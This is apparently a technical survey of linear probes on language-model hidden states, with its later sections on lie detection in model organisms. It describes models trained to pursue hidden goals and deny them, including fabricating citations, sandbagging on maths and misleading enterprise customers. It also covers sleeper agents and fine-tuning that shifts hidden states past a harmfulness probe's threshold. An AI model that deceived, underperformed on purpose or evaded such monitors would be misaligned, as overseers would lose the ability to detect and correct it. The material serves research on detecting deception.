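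*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in four Gemma 3 models, where probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers. To avoid probes that only detect the prompt, the study excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. This doesn't suit every probe, because in one model a probe for evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that it is being tested) worked only in the first layers. Validating on different prompts is a safer way to rule out layers that respond only to the instruction.

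In all four Gemma models, every layer beyond 30% depth had an AUROC above 0.996. The layers selected as best were 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62, but the scores differed so little that these positions mean little. A plot of the scores at every layer is more informative than the number of the best layer. Von Klinski et al. and Bajwa and Poesio break ties by taking the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC.

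An evaluator who can't record every layer can reasonably start near the middle. Sadeghi and Becker fixed their layer in advance at about 44% of the model's depth. When they later tested ten depths, the average AUROC at the chosen layer was within 0.004 of the best average among the ten in each of the three models.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states from every layer on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%. They argue that this is because middle layers have removed much of the low-level detail about the input but still hold information that later layers discard as they prepare to predict the next token. The tasks concern the meaning of texts, so the result makes middle layers a good starting point for lie detection but doesn't show that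 they are best.

The best depth also varies with the property and the model. Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes situations. They suggest that more complex properties take more layers to compute. Earlier work on high-stakes situations selected layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is at 39% depth, compared with 63% for the same property in Llama-3.1-8B.

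### Combining several layers

When several layers do about equally well, the evaluator can average their scores instead of picking one layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, does this with six layers. Each layer has its own probe, and a logistic function converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 so that layers with larger scores don't dominate the average. The study drops a layer if its probe's training loss is 0.6 or more. Random guessing would give about 0.69, so this removes only probes that have learned almost nothing. All six layers passed in the final probes.

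Averaging scores across layers helps only if the errors differ between layers. With six equally good scores, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the random error by 59% if the errors are independent, but by only 4% if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so layers spread across the useful range are likely to help more than six in a row. The extra storage is hard to justify if the best single layer works just as well on validation data.

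### Choosing the token position

The main options are the last token of the prompt, the last token of the response and an average over all response tokens.

The hidden state at the last prompt token exists before the model has written anything, so a probe can flag a problem before the model answers. The wording of the answer can't affect this state, but the state also can't reflect anything that develops while the model writes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared instructed deception with spontaneous deception, which occurs without an instruction to deceive. For spontaneous deception, probes did poorly at the last prompt token but worked on response tokens. The deception may not yet be determined at that point, or the relevant information may not be available to a linear probe.

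The **last response token** suits properties that depend on how the response ends, because the model can attend to the whole response at that position. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, such as the name of a country. Their best result on unseen data, an AUROC of 0.879, came from the last token. Averaging over the reply mixed the signal from that token with the shared opening words.

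The vector at the last word also reflects the word itself. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore use the vector at the special token that ends the model's turn, which is the same in every response and has little meaning of its own.

Averaging over the response works better when the evidence is spread throughout the text. For high-stakes conversations, probes that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774 on unseen data, while the two last-token probes scored 0.687 and 0.686. These averages included the user's messages as well as the model's, because either can make a situation high-stakes. However, a short lie in a long response has little effect on the average.

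An *attention probe* learns to weight each token according to its hidden state, then classifies the weighted average of the hidden states. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy examples, the probe put 38% of the weight on the single token that repeated the user's answer. It came second on high-stakes conversations, with a score of 0.755, and was among the top three for sycophancy. It is a good choice when the evaluator doesn't know which tokens carry the signal, but because it has more parameters to train, it can more easily learn accidental features of the training texts.

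The evaluator can also add a position for the probe to read by asking a follow-up question. In a method from Cooney and colleagues, the model answers, the evaluator asks whether it lied, and the probe reads the hidden state at the model's yes or no. This requires an extra turn, and the probe needs training on conversations that include the question.

Token choice clearly mattered in the sycophancy and high-stakes data above, although its share was only 0.3% in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. That experiment compared only groups of tokens from the response or the chat template, such as the first five or all but the last ten, and did not include the last token of the prompt. An evaluator who has saved several positions can choose between them on validation data, as with layers.

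### Detecting a property and changing it

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs, which can change the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that best detects a property is also the best one to steer with. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

They computed a series of directions, w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d, by varying λ. A small λ gives a strong correction for how the entries vary, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They measured how well each direction detected the property and how strongly it changed the model's behaviour. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction had the same average effect on next-token probabilities in unrelated text.

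In all six combinations of model and property, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected best. Across ten layers, the same pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. For truthfulness, the best detecting direction shifted the model's preference for true over false answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did.

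The best direction for detecting truth can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a true statement raises the first by 1, and the topic adds the same random amount to both. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, because this cancels the effect of the topic. Steering along that direction would raise the first entry but also lower the second, which is unrelated to truth, while steering along the difference of means would raise only the first.

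For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect. Much of that advantage came from using different texts for detection and steering. With matched texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from the formula and did not train logistic regression probes. Bajwa and Poesio trained such probes and found that the difference of means steered better for deception and high-stakes situations, as measured by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For sycophancy, the attention probe's direction steered better, but they did not try steering with the last-token directions, which had detected sycophancy best.

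The best layer for steering can also differ from the best layer for detection. For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio found that steering worked best in layers 6 to 10, while detection worked best at layers 20 and 19. An evaluator who wants to measure a property and also test whether changing it affects the model should choose a direction and a layer separately for each purpose.

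## Reusing a reference vector in later sessions

A language model keeps no hidden states between sessions. When a run ends, the software frees their memory, and the next run starts from the weights and the input text. Chat products that seem to remember earlier conversations add saved notes or messages to the new prompt, and the model computes new vectors from that text. Some serving engines keep the attention cache of a repeated prompt to save time, but the cache holds only values that the same text would produce again.

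An evaluator can compute a reference vector in March and apply it to the same downloaded checkpoint in October, because neither file changes in between. But the provider of a hosted model can change or retire it, and the saved vector is then useless unless someone still has the original weights.

The saved direction d is fixed, so if the reading d · h changes for a given sentence, the hidden state h must have changed. The hardware may have rounded differently, the sentence may follow different text, or the model's weights may have changed. The direction d does not apply to the hidden states of an unrelated model.

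### Rounding differences

Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds down to 256 each time, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A graphics card adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the card, the software and the *batch size* (the number of prompts it processes together). The same checkpoint can therefore produce slightly different vectors for the same text in different sessions.

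Khatri measured how much batch size and number format matter for probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model ran at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16. Khatri recorded hidden states at four depths and four positions: the last prompt token and the fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens. Khatri then trained 768 probes, some linear and some small neural networks, to recognise either positive film reviews or spam messages. That count excludes Gemma in float16, where most of the hidden states overflow. Each probe was trained at batch size 4 in one number format and tested in every other usable configuration.

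At the last prompt token, changing only the batch size gave these median relative distances (the gap between two vectors as a share of their length):

| Number format | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005% |
| float16 | 0.17% | 0.13% | unusable |
| bfloat16 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Float16 has about one-eighth the noise of bfloat16 because it keeps three more binary digits. Vectors at batch sizes 4 and 16 were no further apart than vectors at 4 and 8, so each configuration adds its own random error instead of moving the vectors steadily in one direction away from the original.

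These errors rarely changed the probes' verdicts when both runs processed the same text. At the last prompt token, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300, and no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. In float32, changing the batch size changed none of the 201,960 verdicts.

Verdicts on generated text were less stable because rounding sometimes changed the text. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose between "know" and "have". In one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always chose the more likely word, so the two answers differed from that point on.

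In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the twentieth token, 25% of the pairs of runs had different tokens. Across all changes of format and batch size, 2.76% of verdicts at the twentieth token changed. The rate was 12.9% where the generated text had diverged and 0.15% where it had not.

Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy, which moved by an average of 0.31 percentage points at the twentieth token, because nearly as many verdicts became correct as became incorrect. An evaluator who wants to know whether a probe behaves as it did last month should therefore compare verdicts text by text.

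The divergence can be much larger in long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems with two types of graphics card, two card counts and three batch sizes. Across the twelve configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in bfloat16 and didn't vary in float32. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and doing the arithmetic in 32, which takes less memory than storing everything in 32.

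The simplest protection for an evaluator is to save the generated tokens and replay them, so that later sessions use the same text. Khatri tested probes on fairly easy tasks. A lie detector with a strict threshold could have more readings close to it, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive to rounding.

### When the conversation changes the reading

The same question can give very different readings at the start and end of a conversation, even with identical weights and no rounding error. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each followed by "yes" or "no", and trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer to separate factual answers from false ones.

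They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe now scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled according to the facts, to get a direction that this trick couldn't reverse.

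They tested the new direction on two longer conversations. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. To track the readings, they used the margin

margin = sum over questions of (reading of factual answer − reading of false answer)

For instance, if the probe's reading is 3 for the factual answer to a question and −2 for the false one, the question contributes a difference of 5. If the readings later become −1 and 2, it contributes −3, and the probe gets the question wrong.

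The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions about science and the model's identity, but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's own accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on the general factual questions. An evaluator who checked the probe only with general questions would have concluded that it still worked.

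Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from existing text as if Gemma had produced them. Repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. When the model played both sides of a debate about machine consciousness, the readings moved back and forth with the role. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the readings. The researchers think this fits role-play better than a lasting change in what the model believes.

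The reversal began about a third of the way through the network and persisted in later layers, so choosing a different layer is unlikely to solve the problem. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so a check on a small model could miss it. But the study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and doesn't establish how often ordinary use causes such reversals.

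Readings return to their original values in a new session that doesn't include the earlier conversation. Within a long session, a threshold set on short prompts may not still apply. An evaluator can test this by asking questions with known answers, including some on the conversation's topic, after conversations like the ones they plan to monitor.

### Tracking a conversation against a fixed axis

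Researchers can also use a fixed direction to measure how a model changes during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built one to measure how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They built one vector for each role in much the same way as a persona vector's averages, using 240 questions and five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as a jester, a ghost or a consultant. They also averaged the hidden states of the model's ordinary answers. The axis is

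a = average(ordinary assistant) − average(role vectors)

A high reading on this axis means that the model's hidden states resemble those of its ordinary answers.

To track changes, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. They averaged the hidden states in each reply and projected the average onto the fixed axis. Readings stayed in the usual range in conversations about coding and writing help. They fell substantially in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, in all three models.

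Much of the "drift" depended on the user's latest message, although the word suggests a gradual process. A regression on that message's content explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reading. A low reading at turn 12 may therefore reflect the user's latest message more than it reflects gradual change over the previous eleven turns.

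Lu and colleagues also tested whether low readings came before harmful behaviour. They created 2,750 opening exchanges with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The correlation between the reading in the first exchange and the rate of harmful replies in the second had an absolute value of 0.39 to 0.52, so the reading accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles, for example, were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

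Their threshold also differed in purpose, because it limited how far the hidden states could move from the assistant end rather than triggering an alarm. This limit cut harmful replies to certain jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on other tasks. The best limit was close to the average reading for ordinary assistant answers. If those readings are spread evenly around their average, an alarm set at that value would flag about half of ordinary answers.

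Recording the Assistant Axis alongside another probe, such as a lie detector, might be useful. An unusually low reading on the axis could be a sign that the conversation is unlike those used to test the other probe. Neither study tested this combination.

### Fine-tuned and quantised versions

A probe trained on a model often still works after the model is fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights but starts from the model's existing internal arrangement. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. The training set, XSTest, pairs harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a Python process, with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to the developer's conversational version of each base model and to a version trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1.

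The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest changed only by between −0.011 and +0.027. A calculation shows why such a large rotation can do so little damage. If readings in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where d′ is the gap between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. In the simplest case, with two equally round clouds of points, a rotation of angle θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. For 30° this gives 2.09 × 0.87 = 1.81, and the AUROC falls only to 0.90.

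On the DeepSeek-trained successors, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation available in the new model, more than the 82–86% this formula predicts from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos therefore recommends testing the old probe directly instead of judging it by the angle.

The threshold was less reliable. At their default threshold, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of a second set of requests that sound harmful but aren't. The same probes wrongly flagged 38–68% of those requests when applied to the DeepSeek-trained successors. An evaluator who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed the extra false alarms.

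A probe's threshold can fail after fine-tuning even when the two classes remain separable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower the score of a fixed harmfulness probe. In a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests, the hidden states of both harmful and harmless answers moved in the same direction. The harmful ones crossed the threshold, so the probe stopped flagging them. A new linear probe could still separate the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 on the original model.

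Suppose harmful answers originally have readings around 1, harmless ones around −1, and the threshold is 0. If fine-tuning lowers every reading by 2, the averages become −1 and −3. The AUROC is unchanged, but the old threshold now misses most of the harmful answers. A new threshold of −2 would fix this without a new direction. The training in this experiment deliberately targeted the probe, so ordinary fine-tuning will usually cause a smaller shift.

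The token position also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship on base models and their post-trained versions. For probes applied to tokens within the text, moving them between versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth, equivalent to an AUROC falling from 0.93 to about 0.915. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version performed worse after post-training in four of the six model families, so training a new probe would not fully restore performance there in those families.

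Some probe designs remain more accurate than others after the model is updated. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of a model still in training to predict how well it would do on tasks. One design still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another's fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

There is less evidence about quantised weights. *DECK* compared 4-bit and 16-bit weights and found that the last layer's vectors differed by about 20%, far more than rounding causes during a run. But the size of that difference doesn't determine whether a probe still separates the classes. Khatri didn't test quantised weights. Tsatsos ran the largest base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and its successors in 4 bits and all the other models in 16, so those results don't cover a switch from 16 bits to 4.

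Anyone steering with a saved vector also has to check its strength. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) compares quantised models at settings that produce the same change in behaviour, not at the same steering coefficient. An evaluator should treat a quantised copy as a new version until someone has tested that combination of model and quantisation.

### Unrelated models

A reference vector from one model doesn't work in a separately trained model, because the order of the entries in a hidden state is arbitrary. If a model has two entries per hidden state, someone could swap them everywhere and rearrange the weights to match, and the model would still produce exactly the same text. A vector saved before the swap would then have its entries in the wrong order.

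A hidden state of (2, 1) in the original becomes (1, 2) in the copy, where the two coordinates are swapped. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2.0 in the original but 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 in the copy. Swapping the direction's coordinates as well, to (0.8, 0.6), gives 2.0 again. Two separately trained models may also represent the property itself differently.

Tsatsos cites an example from Anthropic's work on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers trained to misbehave after a trigger. Directions for detecting them worked across models with different hidden goals, but only when the models shared a base model.

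Relationships between directions can still be similar across models. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction along which roles differ ordered the roles similarly in all three of their models, with correlations above 0.92. It is therefore reasonable to look for an Assistant Axis in a fourth model, but the evaluator has to compute it from that model's own hidden states. In principle, a mapping fitted on texts run through both models could translate the old direction, but the translated direction would need the same testing as a newly computed one.

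### What to save with the vector

None of these studies tested the following procedure for reusing a vector. It is an inference from their results.

The saved file should contain everything needed to produce the same reading again. For a probe on Qwen3-8B, the record might look like this:

```
model:      Qwen/Qwen3-8B, revision, hashes of the weight files
software:   library versions, graphics card, bfloat16, batch size 1
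template:   full copy, reasoning mode, system prompt
layer:      h(20) = output of layers[19], not normalised
position:   average over answer tokens, markers excluded
probe:      w, b, and the averages m and deviations s
threshold:  value, texts used to set it, false positive rate
data:       training, validation and test texts, with results
```

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file's contents. If a weight file has the same hash in October as in March, its contents almost certainly haven't changed. A matching model name isn't enough to show this, because the weights can be updated under the same name.

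The evaluator should save a full copy of the chat template, because the text some templates produce depends on the date. Llama 3.2's template, for example, can insert the current date into the system prompt, so the same message produces different tokens and hidden states the next day. The evaluator should also fix the date and save the resulting token ids.

The averages m and standard deviations s are easy to lose, because software often stores them separately from the probe. The evaluator can avoid this by combining them with the weights:

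w · ((h − m) / s) + b = (w / s) · h + (b − (w / s) · m)

The right-hand side gives the same reading from the raw hidden state and needs only one vector and one constant. Either way, the evaluator should not recalculate m and s from each new session's data, because the new averages would cancel any shift that affected every hidden state by the same amount.

### Anchor prompts

An evaluator can also use *anchor prompts* to check quickly that a new session matches the old one. These are a fixed set of texts whose hidden states and readings the evaluator saved with the vector. About 40 texts would be a reasonable start, half with the property and half without. The set should include some long texts and some complete transcripts with the model's answers. Saving the hidden state at one position and layer of Qwen3-8B takes only 8 KB per text.

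When saving the vector, the evaluator runs the anchors several times at different batch sizes to measure the normal noise. Khatri's figure of about 1% in bfloat16 is a useful yardstick until then. At the start of each later session, the evaluator repeats these steps:

1. Check the hashes, and check that the token ids are identical to the saved ones.
2. Run the anchors as fixed text, without generating anything new.
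3. Calculate the relative distance between each new vector and the saved one, and take the median.
4. Compare the new readings and verdicts with the saved ones.

The measurements above are a rough guide to interpreting the distance in step 3. The last three rows are conversions from cosine similarity that assume vectors of equal length.

| What changed | Relative distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
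| Batch size, float16 | 0.1–0.2% | Khatri |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 0.5–1.3% | Khatri |
| Further training by reinforcement learning alone | up to about 2% | Tsatsos |
| 16-bit weights replaced by 4-bit | about 20% | *DECK* |
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | about 28–65% | Tsatsos |

A median difference near 1% in bfloat16 is consistent with rounding. A difference of 20% suggests different weights, a changed template, or an error in the layer or position. A difference of 2% or 3% is harder to interpret, but if the evaluator also saved the anchors in float32, rerunning them in that format nearly eliminates rounding differences while preserving real changes.

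A small distance alone isn't enough, because a few large entries can dominate the length of a hidden state. In the earlier example of two classes with averages (100, 2, 1) and (100, 4, 2), the averages are only 2.2% of a vector's length apart. A 1% change directly from one average toward the other would cover almost half that gap. The same amount of noise spread evenly over 4,096 entries would typically move the reading only 1/64 as much.

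This is why step 4 compares the readings too. A shift in the readings is best measured against the gap between the average readings of the two groups of anchors. If the groups are normally 5 apart and every reading has risen by 1, the shift is a fifth of the gap, and the threshold needs checking even if the vectors have barely moved. A changed verdict may also indicate a problem other than rounding. At Khatri's rate of one in 1,300, rounding would change a verdict among 40 anchors in only about 3% of sessions, although anchors close to the threshold would change more often.

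If the weights have changed, the anchors can't show whether the old vector still works, so the evaluator needs a larger set of labelled texts to test it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes on the unmodified model, checks that they work on new data there, and only then applies them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. This order is sensible because it keeps the evaluator from mistaking the failure of a probe that was never reliable for evidence that the model has changed.

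The evaluator can then compare the old probe with a new one trained on the changed model:

- If the old probe's AUROC holds up but its readings have shifted, the evaluator can keep the direction and set a new threshold on ordinary texts.
- If the old probe does much worse than the new one, the evaluator should replace the direction.
- If both do badly, the property may no longer be linearly readable at that layer and position, and the evaluator has to try others.

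Anchor prompts don't detect the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because each anchor always has the same text before it. The evaluator has to test the probe separately in long conversations and role-play, but only once for each kind of conversation if the checkpoint is fixed.

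## What hidden states show that outputs do not

Hidden states are worth the extra work only if they reveal something that a model's outputs don't. Many models output their reasoning before the final answer, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can also read its logits, the scores for every possible next token. In several experiments, hidden states revealed far more than the answer alone but little more than the reasoning or the logits.

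### Information about the input

A one-word answer leaves out nearly everything the model has processed, and *What do your logits know?* measured how much. Three models that accept images, including Qwen3-VL-8B, each received a picture and a question such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" and were told to reply in one word. The pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects that varied in shape, colour, size and material.

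The researchers trained linear probes to predict these properties from either the hidden state at the best layer or a set of logits, both recorded when the model chose its word. The sets ranged from just "Yes" and "No" to several hundred tokens. Each set contained the tokens that had scored highest for any example in the training data, so a probe received logits for the same tokens on every question. To imitate a commercial service, the researchers also replaced all but the 20 highest logits for each question with the lowest of those 20.

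These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy is the average over the possible values, so guessing among eight colours gives about 0.12.

| What the probe reads | Colour of the object | Material of the object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Logits for "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| About 36 logits | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.51 |
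| About 72 logits | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| About 540 logits | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Only the top 20 visible, best result | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.55 |
| Hidden state | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The answer "yes" does not reveal the sphere's colour, and even predicting the colour from the exact scores of "Yes" and "No" was barely more accurate than guessing. Predictions from the hidden state were right 85% of the time, but predictions from about 72 logits were equally accurate.

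Part of the colour result may come from the question, which sometimes named the colour. The probes could also recover properties that the question hadn't mentioned, though less accurately. The hidden state's advantage was clearer for the number of other objects, which no question mentioned.

The pattern was similar for photographs. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states predicted with 0.94 accuracy whether the picture contained a person. Accuracy was 0.92 with several hundred logits, 0.58 with only the top 20 visible, and 0.50, no better than guessing, with the two answer logits.

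The gap between logits and hidden states had to close as more logits were used, because a few thousand logits are enough to calculate the final hidden state exactly. In this experiment, the last layer was also typically about as informative as the best one, so intermediate layers added little. Hidden states therefore have a large advantage over text and over a service that shows 20 logits, but a much smaller one over the full logits, which anyone with the weights can read.

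An evaluator can see the colour of a sphere in the input picture without using a probe. A probe would be more useful for detecting something the input doesn't contain, such as whether the model represents its own answer as true.

### The same denial, true and false

If two models use the same words to deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has, a judge who sees only the text must give both denials the same score. The AUROC is therefore 0.5, however capable the judge is.

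*Telling FIBS* reports a test of this kind with eight model organisms, which are models that researchers trained to have a known trait. All are versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. One makes up academic citations about AI safety.

In the main comparison, two organisms denied having a goal that only one of them had. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had identical structure. A probe on the hidden states separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on data similar to the probe's training data, it flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

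The probe was trained on a different kind of falsehood. Its training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that contradicts either something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact. In most of them, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply is sometimes true and sometimes false. The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

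For the test, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" to each transcript and scored it twice, once with the reply "Yes." and once with "No." They used the difference between the two scores, which cancels out anything that raises both equally, such as the topic.

This comparison has a weakness because the hidden states came from two sets of weights that may differ for reasons unrelated to lying. A second test kept the weights the same. Each organism answered questions about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, and the probe had to separate the false denials from the true ones. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths.

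The questions differ in this second test, so the topic could affect the scores, but a difference in weights can't explain the result. Each test controls for the other's main weakness, so together they suggest that the probe likely responds to something about the denial itself. The figures may still be somewhat high because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which removed many unclear cases.

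### The logits did as well as the probe

The same study also tested a much simpler score, the *self-report logit*, which is the log-probability of answering "No" to "Did you respond truthfully?" minus that of answering "Yes". Its median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

This works because a model can give the same answer with different degrees of confidence. Suppose it would admit to lying with a probability of 3% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest denial. It denies lying nearly every time in both cases, but the self-report logits are about −3.5 and −6.9. An evaluator could find this difference from text alone by repeating the question 200 times in each case, since the model would admit to lying about six times after the lie and probably not at all after the honest denial. If the probabilities were one in a million and one in a billion, repeating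 the question would be impractical, but the logits would still differ.

So an evaluator could often distinguish the two denials by using two numbers from the model's output, though not by using a single answer. The evaluator needs logits and must be able to insert the follow-up question, but doesn't have to record hidden states or train a probe.

In another test, the probe did better than the self-report logit on three weaker models, Qwen3.5-2B and two smaller models in NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family. The researchers found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards a different answer. With the reasoning removed, the probe had to tell which answers went against the model's earlier choice. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, the probe and the logit were both nearly perfect.

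Both methods can detect a falsehood only if the model treats it as false at that moment. One organism promotes a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally towards users on the free tier. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free users. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model in its free-tier role may in some sense believe the denial. If an evaluator tested only that role, the probe would rarely flag the model's denials, even though the model misleads enterprise customers.

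### An earlier test on the same organisms

Seven of the eight organisms come from Cooney and colleagues, who had found in June 2026 that probes did poorly on them. They started from a problem in earlier tests. A model is lying only if it believes its statement is false, but a model trained to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it or may just be producing a learned response. They surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

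They therefore trained 13 new model organisms of seven types on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form and cites the user's gender as the reason in its reasoning, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

Cooney and colleagues tested whether such a belief was more than a memorised response by using new tasks in which it mattered only indirectly. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6. An earlier organism, trained to believe the user was female, had assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

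They then compared four lie detectors. The first was a probe based on the recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second was a probe on the hidden state at the model's answer to "Did you lie?". The third used only logits, comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The fourth was a judge model that was given the transcript, including the reasoning.

The table shows median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

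| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill-type probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The thresholds, which flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, explain part of the failure. A probe that caught 4% of lies and raised no false alarms would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. But the AUROC fell too, so the thresholds don't explain all of the failure.

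To test whether the training was responsible, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same gender secret through its instructions. The "Did you lie?" probe worked well on this version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused its later failure. The other two detectors did badly even on the instructed version, so they had apparently never learned to recognise this kind of lie.

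The probes in *Telling FIBS* may have done better partly because they had far more varied training data and read more layers and tokens. But the self-report logit did equally well without any training data, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from asking directly about truthfulness and comparing the two possible replies. Selecting clear cases probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Cooney and colleagues had also removed transcripts whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

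The newer probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the organism that does badly at maths, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* takes this as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal until something reminds it. Yet in the earlier study, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Both can be true if the model uses the belief during maths but not when someone asks about its goals. However, the explanation is convenient, since any lie the probe misses could be blamed on a missing belief.

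The judge that read the reasoning did best on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected transcripts in which the reasoning showed the belief. Models whose reasoning didn't show it would be much harder to judge. Still, when a model writes readable reasoning, an evaluator should read it before training a probe. Hidden states are more useful when the reasoning is missing or can't be trusted.

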